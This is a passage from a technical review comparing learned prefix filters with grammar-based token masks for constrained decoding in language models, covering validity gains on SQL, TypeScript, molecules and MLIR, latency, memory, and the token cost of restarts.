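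A grammar can therefore exclude undefined operators if someone has a reliable list of them. PALLA did not need a list because it found the frequent bad names from 50 samples per round.

### Molecules, SQL and TypeScript

The gains in validity were smaller for molecules. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 3 12B already wrote valid molecules more than 83.5 per cent of the time, and the filters did not raise that rate significantly. The filters raised the rate significantly for Llama3.1-8B, but the increase for Qwen2.5-1.5B was significant only at the 90 per cent level. The filters also targeted the drug-likeness score QED, which a SMILES grammar cannot express. The average score rose for all five models, but the increases for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.034) and Qwen2.5-14B were not significant.

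In SQL, only Qwen2.5-1.5B improved significantly, from 25.2 to 37.8 per cent valid queries. Qwen2.5-7B went from 63.0 to 67.5 per cent, which could be chance. The number of problems that each model solved at least once in ten attempts hardly changed.

Grammars alone do little for SQL either. When Li and colleagues, who developed parser stack classification, applied an SQL grammar to three very small models, the share of correct queries rose from 23.1 to 24.9 per cent, from 21.1 to 21.2 and from 0.4 to 1.4. The benefit depends on how much of the task's requirements the grammar contains. In their JSON tests, Llama 3.2 1B's share of correct answers rose from 55.6 to 68.7 per cent with a grammar for the specific format each task required, but only to 56.6 with a general JSON grammar.

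Kim and colleagues did not test a grammar on TypeScript because the language has no official one and the unofficial grammars did not fit the task, in which the model is given a function's first line and completes the rest. The large gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TypeScript is therefore relative to unconstrained generation. A grammar might have achieved much of it, since more than half of this model's failures had the error code that usually means missing punctuation. Type errors are far more common in the stronger models that Mündler and colleagues tested.

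### Time per token

A filter tests only the text the model has just extended. Running even 132 filters of a few lines each is little work for an ordinary processor. A filter that searches the whole text takes longer as the text grows, but this hardly matters for answers of a few hundred tokens.

The time to compute a mask varies much more. Li and colleagues measured these averages with the vocabulary of Llama 3, in microseconds per token:

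| Engine | Java | SQL | JSON formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 309,514 | 324,664 | 26,258 |
| GreatGramma | 21,403 | 20,955 | 8,556 |
| LLGuidance | 1,352 | 826 | 73 |
| Parser stack classification | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

Averages can hide a few very slow masks among many fast ones. *GRID*, a company's paper about its own engine, reports median times for a smaller SQL grammar of 589 microseconds for XGrammar, 15 for LLGuidance and 7 for the company's engine. The slowest 1 per cent of masks took at least 32 milliseconds with XGrammar, 1.2 with LLGuidance and 16 with the company's engine. If the constraint is only a fixed list of names, a specialised method can be faster still. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) reports 0.65 microseconds per step.

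Users notice the effect on the whole system, which is now small for JSON. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two models with about 8 billion parameters on a recent version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A JSON constraint slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, less than the predicted factor of at least 2. With eight texts generated at once, Qwen3-8B fell from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second and Llama-3.1-8B from 1,121 to 1,063. *GRID* reports 1.5 per cent more time per token with 32 SQL queries generated at once. In the tests of XGrammar-2 by Li and colleagues, a different group, constraints made function calls take at most 6 per cent longer.

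Memory can be a bigger problem than time when a server handles many formats. According to *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), a precomputed table of masks takes 77 megabytes for a form with five fields and 1.5 gigabytes for one with 96. Recomputing each mask on the GPU takes 7 to 18 microseconds and cuts memory use to a megabyte or less per format.

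### Tokens lost to restarts

Early rejection saves time on each test, but the model has to generate more tokens. Kim and colleagues counted all the tokens the model generated for each output it returned, including those in rejected attempts.

| Domain | Model | Increase over no filters |
|---|---|---|
| MLIR | average of five | 60.5% |
| Molecules | average of five | 31.3% |
| Summaries | average of five | 26.5% |
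| TypeScript | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 914.1% (46.1 to 467.0 tokens) |
| TypeScript | Llama3.1-8B | 400.2% (167.7 to 838.8 tokens) |
| TypeScript | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | about 80% |
| TypeScript | Gemma 3 12B | about 0% |

A few difficult tasks can account for much of the increase in token use. Qwen2.5-7B used 73.8 per cent more tokens on summaries, mainly because it repeatedly started to reveal names in a few conversations. The worst conversation took 2,139 tokens per summary, compared with an average of 143 without filters.

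These figures compare all returned outputs, valid or not. If a user needs valid output and has an oracle to check it, the filters can reduce the total number of tokens. Without filters, Qwen2.5-14B writes 3.6 MLIR programs on average for each one that compiles (1/0.275). If its increase in tokens was close to the 60.5 per cent average, the filters reduced the tokens needed to the equivalent of about 2.3 unfiltered programs (1.605/0.71).

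The same calculation for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TypeScript gives about 288 tokens per compiling answer without filters (46.1/0.16) and 667 with them (467.0/0.70). But most of the compiling answers without filters were presumably for easy problems. With filters, the model had to keep trying until it had ten answers to every problem, including the hard ones, so the figures do not show that filtering was less efficient at producing the same set of answers.

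#### Why late errors are expensive

Suppose a good output has L tokens and each attempt has probability q of triggering a filter at token k. The model then makes q/(1 − q) failed attempts for each success, so the average number of tokens per returned output is

L + k × q/(1 − q)

If q is 0.8, there are four failures per success. These failures add 40 per cent to the length of the output if the error appears a tenth of the way through, but make the total five times the length of one output if it appears at the end. Llama3.1-8B's increase on TypeScript was about fivefold, and its typical mistake was to add an explanation after finishing the code.

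Storing rejected prefixes, as CARS does, helps less with errors that occur late in the text, because a long prefix rules out only texts that begin with exactly the same tokens. The model can still make the same mistake after slightly different text.

A mask easily prevents this kind of error. If the grammar requires the output to end with the function's closing brace, the mask allows only the end marker after it, so the code is kept and the explanation never starts.

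### Setting up and reuse

A grammar has to be written only once for each language, but engines that prepare tables must prepare new ones for each vocabulary. Park and colleagues prepared their Java grammar in 34 seconds for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and in 261 seconds for one of about 152,000, without changing the grammar.

PALLA must learn a separate set of filters for each combination of model and domain, so the main experiments, with five models and four domains, required 20 sets. Learning them takes no expert, but the filters depend on the model, the prompt and the version of the oracle.

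Learning a filter is also too slow when the format changes with every request, as it often does when software agents call tools. XGrammar-2 prepares a new tool-calling format in about 10 milliseconds, whereas PALLA would first have to collect failures in that format.

### One query through both methods

The column `results.status` from the earlier SQL example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a user asks for the drivers with status code 3 in the Formula 1 database. The oracle is PostgreSQL, accepting one statement at a time. The model writes:

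`SELECT driverId FROM results WHERE results.status = 3; This query finds...`

The text contains two mistakes. The table `results` has a column `statusId` but no column `status`, and an explanation follows the query.

The grammar describes a single `SELECT` statement that ends with a semicolon, and lists all the table and column names in the database. The mask allows `results.status` because another table has a column called `status`. After the semicolon it allows only the end marker, so the explanation never appears. The finished query satisfies the grammar, but PostgreSQL rejects it.

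Two prefix filters can catch both mistakes. One triggers when `results.status` and a space come directly after `FROM results WHERE`. A query can define its own temporary table called `results` in a `WITH` clause, so this filter ignores any text that contains `WITH`. The other triggers when a word follows the closing semicolon. The first filter stops the first attempt at the bad column. A second attempt may get the column right but then add an explanation, which triggers the other filter and forces the model to throw away a correct query.

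With both methods, the mask prevents the explanation and the first filter stops the bad column. The model restarts only for the bad column, because the grammar cannot rule it out.

To compare token counts, suppose the model chooses the wrong column half the time, adds a 40-token explanation to 80 per cent of its queries, and does not store rejected prefixes. The query has 14 tokens. The column filter triggers at token 10 and the explanation filter at token 15. The table leaves out the end marker.

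| Method | Valid share of returned outputs, without a final test | Tokens per valid output, with a final test |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 10% | 460 |
| filters only | 100% | 124 |
| mask only | 50% | 28 |
| both | 100% | 24 |

The mask saves most of the tokens because it prevents a frequent mistake that occurs late. The filter saves only four more tokens, since the bad column also comes late in a short query. Its main benefit here is correctness, because half the returned queries would be wrong without either the filter or testing.

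### Using both

When a filter triggers in a combined system, the simplest response is to discard the text and start again with the mask still on, but the mask still distorts the model's probabilities. Running the grammar check and the filters inside CARS avoids this, because CARS corrects the probabilities for every prefix that either of them rules out. The result is exact if both are sound and the oracle tests each finished output.

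Restarting also handles mistakes that a filter can't reject until later, such as a bad column name before `FROM`. Once the filter can reject the name, choosing a different next token can't fix it.

Kim and colleagues tested filters and grammars separately, but Rath's system combines a mask with restarts. Its last step checks that the program defines every value before using it and gives it the right type. This check covers a rule that the grammar leaves out, but it runs on finished programs, so it is not a prefix filter. It raised the share of accepted arithmetic programs from 45.5 to 52.0 per cent. The smaller rise in linear algebra was not significant. The check wrongly rejected three of 89 valid arithmetic programs because it processes one line at a time and misparsed operations that span several lines. Rath also tried applying the check token by token during decoding, but that version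 reached the token limit on every prompt.

*GRID* combines a mask with feedback. After the model finishes an SQL query, a checker looks for columns that do not belong to their tables. If it finds any, the model gets a list of the errors and one more attempt. The table shows the percentage of queries for questions from Spider that ran without an error.

| Model | No constraint | Mask | Mask, checker and one retry |
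|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (100 questions) | 31.0 | 57.0 | no further gain |
| Qwen2.5-7B (1,034 questions) | 91.0 | 91.3 | 94.5 |

The mask helped the small model a great deal, because that model often broke SQL's syntax. The larger model rarely did, and the mask could not prevent most of its remaining errors. The retries raised the larger model's share of correct answers from 53.7 to 55.2 per cent and the average query length from 35 to 40 tokens. A prefix filter could stop a query at a bad column, but this would save few tokens in queries this short. It could save more in long programs.

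### Choosing between them

A grammar mask works better when the required format has a complete grammar, especially if the format changes often or other software uses the output directly. It also suits models that make many syntax errors or make them late in the output. With the same limit of five retries, Rath's small model wrote acceptable arithmetic programs 52.0 per cent of the time with a mask, and 24.5 per cent when it wrote freely and the system discarded bad programs afterwards.

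Filters are more useful than grammar checks when no grammar can express the requirement, such as keeping private details out of summaries, or when the common errors depend on names and types. Learning a filter makes most sense when one model will perform the same task many times and makes its mistakes early in the output. Filters, like generative compilation, can also run outside an online service, whereas a mask has to run inside it.

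If the model is already good at the task and the oracle is available, neither a prefix filter nor a grammar check may be worth the effort, as with Gemma 3 12B on TypeScript. Switching to a better model can also help more than adding a mask. In Rath's arithmetic tests, a code model with 8 billion parameters reached 68.2 per cent without a mask.
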